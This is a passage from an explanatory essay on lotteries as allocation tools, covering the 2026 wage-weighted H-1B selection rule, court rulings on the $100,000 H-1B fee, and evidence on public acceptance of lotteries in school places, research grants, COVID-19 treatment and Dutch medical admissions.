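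Critics also argued that the rule was arbitrary and that the department lacked the authority to make it. In 2019, the department had said that giving priority by wage would require a change in the law. It now argues that the law doesn't specify how to choose among applications that arrive at the same time. It cites *Walker Macy v. USCIS* (2017), in which a federal court upheld the equal lottery and noted that processing such applications in order could also be random. The decision supports the agency's freedom to choose a procedure, but the court didn't consider whether the odds could lawfully depend on wages.

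The rule took effect on February 27, 2026, and the National Law Review reports that USCIS completed the first weighted draw by March 31. The law firm Ogletree reports that after the filing period ended on June 30, the agency had received enough petitions and would hold no further rounds that year. The next registration period should open in spring 2027.

Courts have ruled against the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas that President Trump announced in September 2025, a separate policy from the weighted draw. According to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026), a federal judge ruled for 20 states that had challenged the fee. In another case, reported in Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*, a judge found that agencies had violated required rulemaking procedures when they implemented it.

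Early results are consistent with the new odds. Wolfsdorf's *H-1B Cap Reached* reports that 17.7% of selected registrations were at level I, compared with the department's estimate of 28% under equal odds. The calculation with no double wins predicts about 16%. But registrations also fell from 343,981 to 211,600, and the workers employers stopped registering may have differed from the rest. We therefore can't be certain that the lottery's weights explain the whole change.

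A rejected worker also can't work out their own chance of selection, because USCIS hasn't published the selection rate for the new draw, Ogletree notes. The public knows that level IV workers got four entries, but not how likely each entry was to be selected.

### Do people accept lotteries?

People often dislike a lottery even when they think it is fair. In *Decisions by coin toss* (2010), the psychologists Gideon Keren and Karl Teigen asked participants to judge dilemmas with no decisive argument for either option. Many still opposed tossing a coin. Participants found it especially inappropriate in matters of life and death, even when they agreed that both people should have the same chance of being saved. They also objected more to a coin than to the general idea of choosing at random, so the way an institution describes or performs a draw may affect whether people accept it.

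These were reactions to imagined cases, but real lotteries have also caused anger. Saunders mentions the public outcry when Brighton and Hove, in England, began allocating school places by lottery. Many parents had expected a place at a nearby school, so some of the anger may have been about losing an advantage.

Scientists seem more favorable. Goldberg and colleagues cite surveys in which most PhD-level scientists supported some randomization in grant funding. One of these covered people who had applied between 2013 and 2019 for New Zealand's Explorer Grants, which fund unconventional health research by lottery. Of the 126 who replied, 63% found the lottery acceptable for those grants and 25% didn't. For other types of grants, 40% were in favor and 37% against.

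Only 39% of the applicants the researchers contacted took part, and past winners were more supportive than losers, so the survey may overstate support. Several respondents said they approved of a lottery if reviewers had first funded the outstanding proposals and removed the ineligible ones. This is an argument for a partial lottery and suggests that survey support for "a lottery" may depend on which design people have in mind.

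Weighted lotteries can attract complaints from both sides. Some commenters on the H-1B proposal objected that it took away equal chances, while another objected that a worker with a $300,000 salary still couldn't be certain of winning.

Hospitals nevertheless used weighted lotteries for scarce treatments during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020, Pennsylvania recommended a design by Douglas White and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh for allocating drugs such as remdesivir. Essential workers and people from disadvantaged neighborhoods got 1.25 times the basic chance of treatment, while people expected to die within a year from another illness got half the basic chance. If the basic chance was 40%, the first two groups would have a 50% chance and the third a 20% chance.

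Essential workers got higher odds because of the risks they took, and residents of poor neighborhoods got them because the pandemic hit those areas harder. Patients who were expected to benefit less got lower odds. Nobody can derive 1.25 from such different kinds of reasons, but the design's adoption shows that some doctors and officials found a weighted lottery workable in an emergency. It isn't evidence that patients who lost the draw accepted the result.

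The Netherlands has much longer experience with weighted odds. From 1972, it admitted medical students by a lottery that gave better chances to applicants with higher school grades. In the 1990s, a student with an average of 9.6 out of 10 lost the draw three times, which caused a national controversy. The government responded by guaranteeing places to applicants averaging at least 8 and kept the lottery for the others. It abolished the lottery in 2017, then allowed universities to use one again from 2023.
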